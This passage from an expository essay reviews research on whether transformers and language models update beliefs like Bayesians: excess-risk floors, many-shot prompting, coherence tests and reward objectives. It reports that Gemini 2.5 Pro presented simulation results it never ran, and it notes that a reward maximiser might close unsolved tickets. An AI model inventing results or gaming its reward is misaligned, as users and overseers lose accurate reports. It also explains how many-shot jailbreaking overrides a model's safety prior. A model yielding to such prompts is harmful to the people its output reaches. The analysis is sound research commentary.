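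As prompts grew, two of the three simple methods seemed to converge on the Bayesian's predictions, but the transformer's squared distance from those predictions stopped falling after a few examples. A crude method that always gives the ten fits equal weight had a similar curve. The transformer may also have failed to learn how many frequencies there were, though the similarity between the curves is weak evidence for that.

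Unfamiliar prompt lengths could explain some of this. The training length of 50 examples corresponds to about the 0.6 quantile, so the ratio of 1.45 comes from prompts longer than any the network had trained on. But prompt length can't explain all of it, because the ratio had begun to rise before 50 examples, and in most settings Joo and Klabjan saw no clear break there.

### What follows from a floor

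Joo and Klabjan's theorem assumes that after some number of examples, the transformer's excess risk never drops below a fixed floor, $\Delta$. Let $B(t)$ be the Bayes risk after $t$ examples, and suppose the Bayesian first reaches the target error after $N$ examples. The transformer then needs at least $k$ more, where $k$ is the smallest number for which

$$B(N-1) - B(N+k) > \Delta$$

In other words, the extra examples must reduce the Bayes risk by more than the floor adds. The left side is also the amount of information those examples carry about the next answer. Since each example usually carries less than the one before, harder targets require more extra examples. A second theorem shows that the lower bound on $k$ can stay the same as targets get harder only if a single example always carries at least as much information as the floor, or if examples hardly lose value as they accumulate.

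For a rough illustration, Joo and Klabjan let the Bayes risk fall as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The Bayesian then needs $1/q^2$ examples to reach an error of $q$, and a model with constant excess risk $\Delta$ needs $1/(q-\Delta)^2$. These are the approximate numbers of examples for two values of the excess risk:

| Target error | Bayesian | Excess risk 0.05 | Excess risk 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 44 | 28 |
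| 0.1 | 100 | 400 | 123 |
| 0.06 | 278 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 2,500 | Never | 10,000 |

With an excess risk of 0.05, the model needs less than twice as many examples as the Bayesian to reach a risk of 0.2, but four times as many to reach 0.1. It cannot reach 0.02, however long the prompt is.

The multiples depend on how fast the Bayes risk falls. If it falls as $1/t$, a target of twice the floor takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many. That rate probably fits Joo and Klabjan's own task better, since it has at most 21 weights to learn.

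The theorem doesn't establish that a floor exists. Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but their evidence for a floor is that the measured curves look flat over the lengths they tested. Suppose the excess risk were always half the Bayes risk, and the Bayes risk fell as $1/t$. The transformer would always need 1.5 times as many examples as the Bayesian, but it could reach any accuracy. With prompts of at most 100 examples, this would be hard to distinguish from a floor.

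### Whether scale removes the floor

Joo and Klabjan tested the effect of scale in one of their nine settings. They multiplied the transformer's layers, attention heads and width by a half, two and three. In other runs they lengthened the training prompts from 50 examples to 100 and 200. Larger networks and longer training prompts both lowered the excess risk, and longer training prompts helped most with long test prompts. But excess risk did not fall towards zero at any network size as examples accumulated. With 50-example training prompts, it rose sharply beyond about 100 examples, and the rise began no later in larger networks.

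This is a problem for the idea that context alone will bring a model to the ideal, but much less of one for the forecast about capacity. In the table, reducing the excess risk from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the examples needed for an error of 0.1 from 400 to 123, while the Bayesian needs 100. If scale keeps lowering the floor, the gap at any fixed accuracy eventually closes, though the larger model will always be just as inefficient at some harder target. Four small networks in one setting can't show whether the floor would keep falling.

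Bordelon and colleagues' law for regression suggests that it would, since the loss that remains with unlimited context goes to zero as depth and width grow together. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) proves something similar for a simplified model, in which one part of the error shrinks geometrically with depth and the other shrinks as the prompt grows. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (Liu, Tan and Xie, 2025) shows that transformers can learn to classify from a prompt at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. These results are evidence against an unavoidable floor on the error, but they don't guarantee that ordinary training will find a network that performs this well.

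A network also has to use its examples in the right way. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023) studies networks trained on artificial datasets to make predictions from a new dataset in the prompt. If the true pattern could be almost anything, a network that keeps giving weight to examples far from the query would have a bias that no amount of context removes.

*Universal priors* (2026) describes another possible cause, which applies when prompts are longer than those in training. Its task is to estimate the hidden averages behind a list of counts. A transformer trained on lists of length $n$ and tested on longer lists of length $n_{\text{test}}$ behaved much like a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to the power $n/n_{\text{test}}$. People's answers to the urn task show the same kind of down-weighting. Such a network, trained on 50 items and given 100, would give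 each item half weight, so the longer list would be worth no more than the shorter one. Longer training prompts would lower the resulting floor.

Better training might help without longer prompts. According to *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers overfit to the length of their training text, and training for longer makes this worse. The paper tests a remedy called dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. After training with dropout on texts of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), the small language model SmolLM3 could find a planted fact without error in texts 64 times as long. But finding one fact is much easier than weighing a hundred noisy examples, so this doesn't show that dropout would remove the excess risk.

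### Many examples in large language models

By 2024, some language models could take prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues led the systematic study of this many-shot prompting and, according to *AdapShot* (2026), found substantial gains from hundreds of examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples and sometimes exceeded that of models fine-tuned on data from the same source.

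Such gains can occur even as the gap grows, since Joo and Klabjan's transformers also kept improving while their gap grew. Nobody can calculate ideal performance on real language tasks, so we don't know how many examples a Bayesian learner would have needed.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the Bayesian account by the shape of the learning curve. Suppose a model is unsure which of two tasks it faces. The task in the prompt has a prior probability of $\rho$ and gives each correct answer a probability of $P$, while the alternative gives it a probability of $Q$. After $n$ examples, the model should give the next correct answer a probability of

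$$\frac{\rho\,P^{Kn+1} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{Kn+1}}{\rho\,P^{Kn} + (1-\rho)\,Q^{Kn}}$$

where $K$ is a fitted number for how much the model learns from each example. With $\rho = 0.01$, $P = 0.8$, $Q = 0.4$ and $K = 1$, the probability is 0.40 with no examples, 0.50 after five, 0.76 after ten and 0.80 after twenty.

On small transformers trained on artificial text like Xie and colleagues', this formula extrapolated best. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to the first 5% of each curve, its average error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law. The advantage disappeared with seven Gemma and Llama language models of up to 405 billion parameters. A logistic curve with no Bayesian motivation fitted slightly better on average, and most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude only that these models' behaviour is compatible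 with Bayesian learning.

The formula doesn't rule out the inefficiency that Joo and Klabjan found. A low $K$ multiplies the number of examples the model needs by a constant factor, so the inefficiency could grow only if $K$ fell as the prompt got longer. Arora and colleagues also left out the last 10% of each context window because many models got worse there. That is sensible for fitting a curve, but it removes the prompts that would test the ideal most severely.

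Even so, the Bayesian account explains many-shot jailbreaking well. In this attack, someone fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's prior probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. A lower prior gives little protection because a few more examples offset it. With the numbers above, the two tasks become equally likely after about 7 examples, and cutting the prior a hundredfold, to 0.01%, only raises this to about 13.

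Adding examples to a prompt can make a model less accurate. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Llama models using example messages to a bank, sorted into 77 kinds of request. The 8-billion-parameter model improved until it had 50 to 70 examples of each kind, or roughly 4,000 to 5,400 in all, and then levelled off. The 70-billion-parameter model did better with fewer examples, but its accuracy dropped with the longest prompts.

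Performance that levels off is consistent with the ideal, because even a Bayesian will misread some ambiguous messages, but a drop is inconsistent with it unless the task falls outside the model's prior. Upasani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and both models date from 2024, so the drop may not occur in current systems.

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that, in a different test, replacing randomly chosen examples with retrieved solutions to difficult problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved solutions were much longer and sometimes distracted the model from the question.

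Whether a long prompt helps seems to depend on how much evidence the model has to combine. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks that a model can do by finding the most similar examples from tasks that require it to use all of them. The best of the 12 models tested did well on the similar-example tasks with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens, but many models got significantly worse at 16,000 tokens on the tasks that require every example. An ideal Bayesian uses all the relevant evidence, so a model's success at finding similar examples reveals little about how close it is to that ideal.

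### Belief updating over long games

Repeated games test this more directly, because each move gives a player new evidence to combine with the earlier moves. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), language models played against an opponent of one of two types, and the prompt gave each type's probability of playing each action. If the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second 63%, every A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in the first round or the fifteenth.

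Sobotka and colleagues asked the models for their beliefs and also trained a linear probe to read them from the models' internal vectors. They compared each change in log odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in the early rounds but too little in later ones. If a model makes only half the required change in log odds, an A multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25.

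The direction and relative size of the updates became less reliable too. The correlation between the internal updates and the Bayesian ones fell to less than half its starting value by round 10. It fell that far by the third turn in a poker game and a word game about finding an impostor. The evidence from those two games is weaker because Sobotka and colleagues had to use language models' own probabilities to work out what each move implied.

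The games were short, so the models weren't running out of context. A fixed penalty on changing beliefs doesn't explain the pattern either, because it would shrink the updates by the same fraction in every round. To explain the pattern, the penalty would have to grow with the length of the game.

Measurement error may account for part of the decline. Late in a game the right belief is often close to certainty, where a move from 99.0% to 99.6% is about the same change in log odds as a move from 50% to 69%. A probe or a stated estimate could easily miss the first change because it is only 0.6 percentage points.

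The stated beliefs of newer commercial models also drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer. Written reasoning may have slowed the drift by letting these models go back over the whole history step by step, but they differ from the others in many other ways.

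## Large language models: do size and reasoning make beliefs more Bayesian?

Without a list of the tasks in a language model's training data, researchers can't calculate the ideal answer to most questions. They can still check whether the model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, as a Bayesian's must under any prior.

### Testing coherence without knowing the prior

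One test compares changes in belief with the evidence that caused them. For two hypotheses, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and some evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires that

$$\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the change in the log odds, and the right side is the strength of the evidence. A researcher can get every term from the model itself.

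A Bayesian's beliefs must also have the martingale property, which means that her current belief equals the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. After one late train, the newcomer puts the chance of another at 32%. If tomorrow's train is late, she will raise her forecast for the following day to 44%, and if it is on time, she will lower it to 26%. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 32%. If it were 40%, she would already have a reason to forecast 40% today. The property applies when the order of the observations carries no information.

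The law of total probability relates a forecast to its parts:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

Before seeing any trains, the newcomer should put the chance of a late one at $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 18\%$. If she accepted those four probabilities but said 25% when asked directly, her forecast would depend on how someone asked for it.

Incoherent beliefs also allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, like the pair of 60p bets for and against rain. Filbry, Melo and Gal give a real example in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. At those prices, a pair of bets that each pay £1 if they win would cost £1.05 and pay back £1, a loss of 5p.

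A forecaster can pass these tests and still be far from the ideal. A newcomer who was certain from the start that her line was bad would be perfectly coherent, but she would forecast a 50% chance of a late train every day and never learn anything. The tests can therefore show that a model is not Bayesian, but they can't show that it has a sensible prior.

### Size and the direction of updates

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, applied the test of updates to five families of models trained only to predict text. In one item, they measured the probability a model assigned to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for reading "social observers". They also measured the probability the model assigned to that preference for an admirer of each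 author. Across ten topics, this gave 6,460 comparisons between the update a model made and the one its own probabilities required. The correlation between the two, which they call the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the same measure that Sobotka and colleagues followed over long games.

These are the results for the smallest and largest models that the researchers list for each family:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coherence coefficient | Size of updates (1 is ideal) |
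|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 to 1.61 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.33 |
| Pythia | 0.21 to 12.00 | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 to 10.31 | 0.59 to 0.69 | 0.30 to 0.35 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 to 8.03 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 to 14.77 | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.39 to 0.48 |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This figure measures how regularly coherence rose with size, not how coherent any model was. In every model family, the coefficient rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for each tenfold increase in size. It can't keep rising at that rate for long, because it is itself a correlation and can't exceed 1. The models tested are too small to show where the rise slows.

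A correlation also ignores the size of the updates. A model that always made half of the required change in log odds would have a perfect coefficient. All the models changed their beliefs too little. For the largest Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. Larger models usually came closer to the right size of update too, but this improvement was smaller and less regular, and in the GPT-2 family the updates shrank slightly as the models grew.

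Imran and colleagues don't know why the updates were too small, but they suspect it has something to do with the evidence phrases being much less probable than the names. Random errors in the measured probabilities would also make the updates look too small, so the true shortfall may be smaller than measured.

They chose a correlation because the obvious alternative, the average error in the updates, would give a perfect score to a model that assigned the same probability to every word in its vocabulary. For such a model, no evidence would favour either hypothesis and its beliefs would never change, so its error would be zero. They think a measure of that kind may explain why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

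Greater knowledge may account for some of the rise in the coefficient. If a small model doesn't associate Austen with social observation, its required and actual updates will both be mostly noise, and the correlation between them will be low. A larger model has learned the association, so it could score higher without being any better at weighing evidence.

### Coin flips

Forecasting coin flips requires hardly any knowledge, and the ideal forecast is easy to calculate. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses coin flips to test whether language models satisfy the martingale property. It motivates the test with a drug trial in which a company gives a language model the results for the first 50 of 100 patients and has it invent the rest. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they should leave the model's forecast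 unchanged.

Falck and colleagues showed models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them generate more. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 flips, more of them drifted outside it. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest version of the older GPT-3. The researchers suggested that the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may be responsible. They concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

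The test becomes very strict if the generated sequence is long. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each flip has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 flips. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the sequences short enough that ordinary approximation errors shouldn't decide the outcome. Their results still count against exact Bayesian inference in the models of 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models were approaching it.

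In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute models' errors in forecasting coin flips more to their priors than to how they update. Every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% when the prompt stated a different bias. Three example flips improved the forecasts considerably, but even 100 did not fully correct them.

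To see how the models weighed each flip, Gupta and colleagues switched the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. The models adapted faster than a Bayesian who weighed all the flips equally would have. The researchers got a better fit by assuming that a model keeps running counts of heads and tails and multiplies both by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version. At 0.88, the whole history never counts for more than about eight flips, and at 0.47 it counts for fewer than two.

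Discounting old flips is sensible if the coin might change, but it wastes evidence if the coin is fixed. It would then put a floor under the model's excess risk, like the one Joo and Klabjan suspected in their small transformers. The experiment used a changing coin, so it doesn't show how strongly the models would discount flips of a fixed one.

Gupta and colleagues found that size made little difference among Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and the largest was mostly further from the correct probabilities than the smaller ones. Imran and colleagues had found a clear improvement with size in the same family. Both results can be right because the studies used different measures. A bad prior or an update of the wrong size increases the distance from the correct probability, which Gupta and colleagues measured, but doesn't affect the coherence coefficient that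 Imran and colleagues used.

*BayesBench* (2026) reports a more complicated effect of size. Its models saw up to 100 flips, one per turn, from coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The larger the model, the more clearly its forecasts distinguished the three coins. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, but larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%. For example, after 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives the next flip a 74.5% chance of heads. A large model's forecast of 95% would distinguish this coin from a fair one more clearly than a small model's overly cautious 60%, but it would be further from the Bayesian answer.

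This is a problem for the forecast that larger models approach the ideal, since some seem to have gone past it. A change of objective might explain this, like the newcomer's when she gets credit only for predicting each morning correctly.

Current models at least update in the right direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 combinations of model and settings, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol, on everyday inferences. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Each model gave a probability before and after learning one new fact. In every combination, the probability moved in the right direction by an average of between 16 and 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15, the models moved less when the prompt attributed the fact to an unnamed person, which seems reasonable. The data show only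 which way each fact should push a belief, so Jhang draws no conclusion about whether the models moved too much or too little.

### Seven frontier models

A harder test is whether a model's separate judgments agree. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), Potash tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. In each problem, the model has to infer something unstated, such as whether a news source is careful, from some records.

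In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them is a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette. The records imply a 25.8% chance that the Gazette is careful. The chance that the plant will close is 11.4% if the Gazette is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another, and then measured the gap between the direct forecast and the one implied by the parts as a difference in log odds. A model that got the parts right but gave a direct forecast of 40% would have a gap of 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

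Some of the gap might come from small changes in wording. Potash therefore asked some of the questions in three ways and separated the noise caused by rewording from the persistent part that remained:

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
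| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent part can exceed the average gap because its calculation gives large gaps extra weight. The estimates are also rough, with a 95% interval of 0 to 0.14 for Opus.

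The two best models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and the largest average gap among the seven models was about 4.5 times the smallest. All seven were nearly perfect on artificial problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the records used words such as "usually" and the forecast depended on several linked claims. On those problems, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku.

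The companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so this is not a direct test of capacity. The closest comparison is between Opus and Haiku, which come from the same developer. The average gap for Haiku, the smaller and faster model, was three times that for Opus. This fits the forecast, but the two models may also differ in their training.

Coherent forecasts were not always accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct forecasts were off by an average of 0.34 in log odds, about four times its average gap. Some of that error comes from having to guess which number the author of a problem meant by "usually". But less coherent forecasts did tend to be less accurate. In every model, forecasts with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less.

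Filbry and colleagues found much more incoherence when they looked for Dutch books in questions about real future events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, each involving an event and its opposite, the same event described in different words, or a series of increasingly demanding events. In one series, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75% of it, which is incoherent because controlling at least 75% means also controlling at least 70%.

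When each question came in a separate conversation, the models were open to a Dutch book more than half the time for nearly every kind of scenario. These rates exaggerate the problem, because a discrepancy of one percentage point counts as much as a discrepancy of 20 points. The researchers also left some randomness in each answer, which is enough to produce small discrepancies. When all the related questions came in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

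These two models have evidently learned the rules of probability and can follow them when their earlier answers are in the context. They lack a single set of beliefs that persists between conversations. More context gives them a record to stay consistent with, but that record doesn't carry over to other conversations.

### What written reasoning adds

A transformer's depth limits how many successive steps it can compute before producing the next token. When it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and every layer can work on it. Written reasoning therefore lets a model carry out longer calculations than its depth would otherwise allow.

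*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested whether models could identify invented types of protein from a series of measurements, given the exact statistical properties of each type. One small example had four equally likely types and one measurement. To find the answer, the model has to subtract each type's average from the measurement, square the result, divide it by twice the variance, take an exponential, scale it, and compare the four results. The correct probabilities are 96.7% for one type, 3.3% for another and practically zero for the other two. Gemma 4 31B picked the right type without reasoning but gave it a probability of only 64.3%, whereas with reasoning it gave the correct 96.7%.

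The full experiment used eight types, six available measurements and 40 runs. At each step, the model updated its beliefs and chose the next measurement. The researchers compared its beliefs with those of a Bayesian who had seen the same results, and its success with that of a Bayesian who chose its own measurements. Without reasoning, all five models' beliefs soon moved far from the Bayesian's, and the models ended up giving the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than the Bayesian. The weaker models did no better than chance. With reasoning, three newer models came close to the exact Bayesian answer after any number of measurements, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as successfully as the Bayesian.

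This comparison used the same models with reasoning switched on and off, so it isolates the effect of inference compute better than a comparison between different models. Reasoning also helped in games of twenty questions about animals. Nobody could specify the correct probabilities in these games, so the researchers tested each model's beliefs against its own judgments of how well each animal would fit each answer. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

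Potash found no such benefit from longer reasoning. The two most coherent models in that study reasoned the least, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used more than 30 times as many tokens as either and came third. This could reflect other differences between the models. Even within a single model, a simple comparison can mislead because harder questions can produce both longer reasoning and larger gaps, so Potash compared different wordings of the same question. For each of the seven models, the wording that led to more reasoning did not reliably produce more or less coherent answers.

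The two results are compatible, because further reasoning adds little once a model has taken the steps that a calculation requires. All seven of Potash's models could reason at any length within a fixed effort setting, so Potash measured the effect of a few extra tokens on models that had probably already done most of the useful reasoning. Filbry and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. They also noticed that their models often kept checking the right answer for thousands of tokens after finding it.

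### What more computation cannot fix

Another way to spend inference compute is to ask the same question many times and average the answers. If each answer has a consistent bias $b$ and independent random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ answers has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More samples shrink the second term but don't change the first. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap in Potash's test, but the table's figures imply that averaging ten wordings would cut GLM's typical gap from 0.54 to 0.20, and Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.32. With unlimited wordings, GLM's would approach 0.11 and Gemini's 0.28. A fixed correction wouldn't remove Gemini's remaining error either, because its direct forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others.

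Some problems also require more computation than anyone could supply. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, is NP-hard. An efficient method for all such networks would also provide efficient methods for a huge class of other problems that have none so far, and most computer scientists doubt that it exists. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since 30 yes-or-no unknowns have about a billion possible states and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A method that checks every state needs about a thousand times more computing power to handle ten more unknowns.

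Many practical networks have a structure that allows shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Filbry and colleagues made a harder version of the protein task in which the properties affected each other in complicated ways, so that no formula gave the exact probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose to estimate them by random simulation. It had no means of running a simulation, but it reported results as if it had. In an example with four types, it gave a probability of 85% to a type whose true probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it ruled out two types with a combined probability of 42%.

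Once it could run Python code, the same model wrote a correct simulation with a million samples for each type. All four of its probabilities were then within 1.5 percentage points of the researchers' estimates. On this task, running code helped much more than further reasoning, so a forecast about a model's behaviour needs to specify which tools it will have.

Simulation also has limits. Making the answer ten times as precise generally takes a hundred times as many samples, and a simple simulation will hardly ever produce evidence that occurs in only one simulated world in a billion. For the hardest problems, even good approximations can be infeasible. The weak form of the forecast can still hold, since average error may keep falling as budgets grow. The strong form is less likely to hold, because on some questions no practical budget may be enough to produce the ideal answer.

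Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers added, which distracted some of the models. In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. They sensibly relied mainly on hours of study when they reasoned briefly, but some shifted towards less informative habits, such as sleep, when they reasoned for longer. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

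The researchers tested 2025 models on tasks designed to provoke errors, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They do conflict with a simple optimality account, in which extra time never lowers average accuracy because the reasoner can always stop early. In the grades task, the models seem to have started with a reasonable prior and abandoned it as they reasoned longer.

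### Training for coherence

Developers can also train for coherence directly. The organisation LawZero has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would forecast but not pursue goals, and this proposal motivated Potash's test. Training would reward probabilities that match the Bayesian posterior and penalise inconsistent ones. None of the seven models in the test were trained this way.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on a small scale, partly in reply to Falck and colleagues. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence. Its own earlier answers gave it no new information, so its probabilities should have stayed the same on average. Instead, they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

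Kim and colleagues describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, but this is debatable because a model given its own earlier answers may simply continue the pattern. On a test of common sense, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when the researchers took its answer from a long sequence. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate conversations restored accuracy to 78%.

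They then trained the model so that its forecast for its next answer matched the forecasts it would make several answers later. This greatly reduced the drift. It also improved the match between confidence and accuracy in some cases, but not all. On the common-sense test with five starting answers, the average mismatch fell from 10.7 percentage points to 6.7 after training. On a science test with one starting answer, it rose from 12.5 points to 19.4. The researchers acknowledge that the training makes a model's forecasts consistent with one another, which is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

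Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models trained using an outside standard. The models recommend flights to a user whose preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are unknown. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user preferred. An ideal Bayesian assistant updates its beliefs about the user after each round and recommends the flight with the highest expected value.

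They compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B that an earlier team had produced. The original agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is chance level. A version trained on the users' actual choices agreed 69% of the time, and a version trained to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time.

Copying a Bayesian's guesses worked better than learning from the user's actual choices because, with limited data, the guesses are a much less noisy training signal. In the first round, the user's actual choice is mostly chance from the assistant's point of view, so a model can learn little from it about how to use evidence. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on what the assistant could have known. With unlimited data, the chance variation would average out, and training on actual choices would lead to the posterior predictive.

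The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model that learned from actual choices, because the score measures agreement with the assistant that the other model learned to copy. The flight most likely to be the user's favourite also doesn't always have the highest expected value, since it might be slightly better than the others for 60% of plausible users and terrible for the rest.

But the model that copied the Bayesian had learned more than to give the right answer. When it was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Bayesian's second choice and 17% to the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the model trained on actual choices. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple probes to read beliefs about the user's preferences from each network's internal vectors. The beliefs from the model that had copied the Bayesian were closer to the correct ones. Transferring them into the other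 model made its recommendations more Bayesian, though not fully so.

All three versions have the same size, number of layers and context length, so none of the improvement from 33% to 84% came from loosening a limit on capacity. The original model had enough capacity to behave in a nearly Bayesian way on this task, but its earlier training had not led it to do so. A larger model with the same earlier training might also have done better, but this experiment didn't test that. Likewise, if next year's models are more coherent, their size may not be the reason, because their developers may have started to train for coherence.

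## What the ideal implies about goals

Coherent beliefs don't determine goals. A newcomer who forecast trains perfectly might still not want to catch one, and a model whose probabilities exactly matched a Bayesian's could use them for many purposes. What the model would do without resource limits depends on its training objective, and developers usually train language models on two objectives, first predicting text and then earning reward.

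### The perfect predictor and the perfect reward maximiser

In pretraining, the ideal is a posterior predictive distribution, whose prior might cover only the training tasks or the whole distribution they were drawn from. People wrote the text before training began, so the predictor's forecasts can't change it, and the predictor can't lower its loss by making the world easier to predict. The objective therefore doesn't reward bringing about one state of the world over another. Given the first half of a beginner's chess game, a perfect predictor would forecast a beginner's blunders, even if it could also forecast a grandmaster's moves.

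The ideal model can still produce text that serves a goal, because people with goals wrote much of its training data. If the prompt contains the first few emails of a fraud, the most likely continuation is another attempt to get the victim's money, and software that sent such emails would do real harm. But the goal comes from the writer the model is imitating, so it can change with the prompt.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a grader gives it a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The ideal is now the policy with the highest expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one output scores higher than all the others, the ideal policy produces it every time. Asked repeatedly for a poem, a perfect predictor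 would write many different poems, while a perfect reward maximiser would keep writing the top-scoring one. Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

A reward function usually doesn't capture what people want perfectly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. For example, a company might reward an assistant for closing support tickets because a closed ticket usually means a satisfied customer. A perfect maximiser of that reward would also close tickets for problems it hadn't solved.

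We can't tell which ideal a future model will approach just from knowing that it will have ten times the capacity of today's models. Two networks of the same size, one trained only to predict and the other only to maximize reward, could behave less alike as they grew.

### How reward changes a predictor

Developers often combine the two objectives. They start with a pretrained base model, $\pi_0$, and train a policy $\pi$ to earn reward while penalising it for moving away from the base model:

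$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

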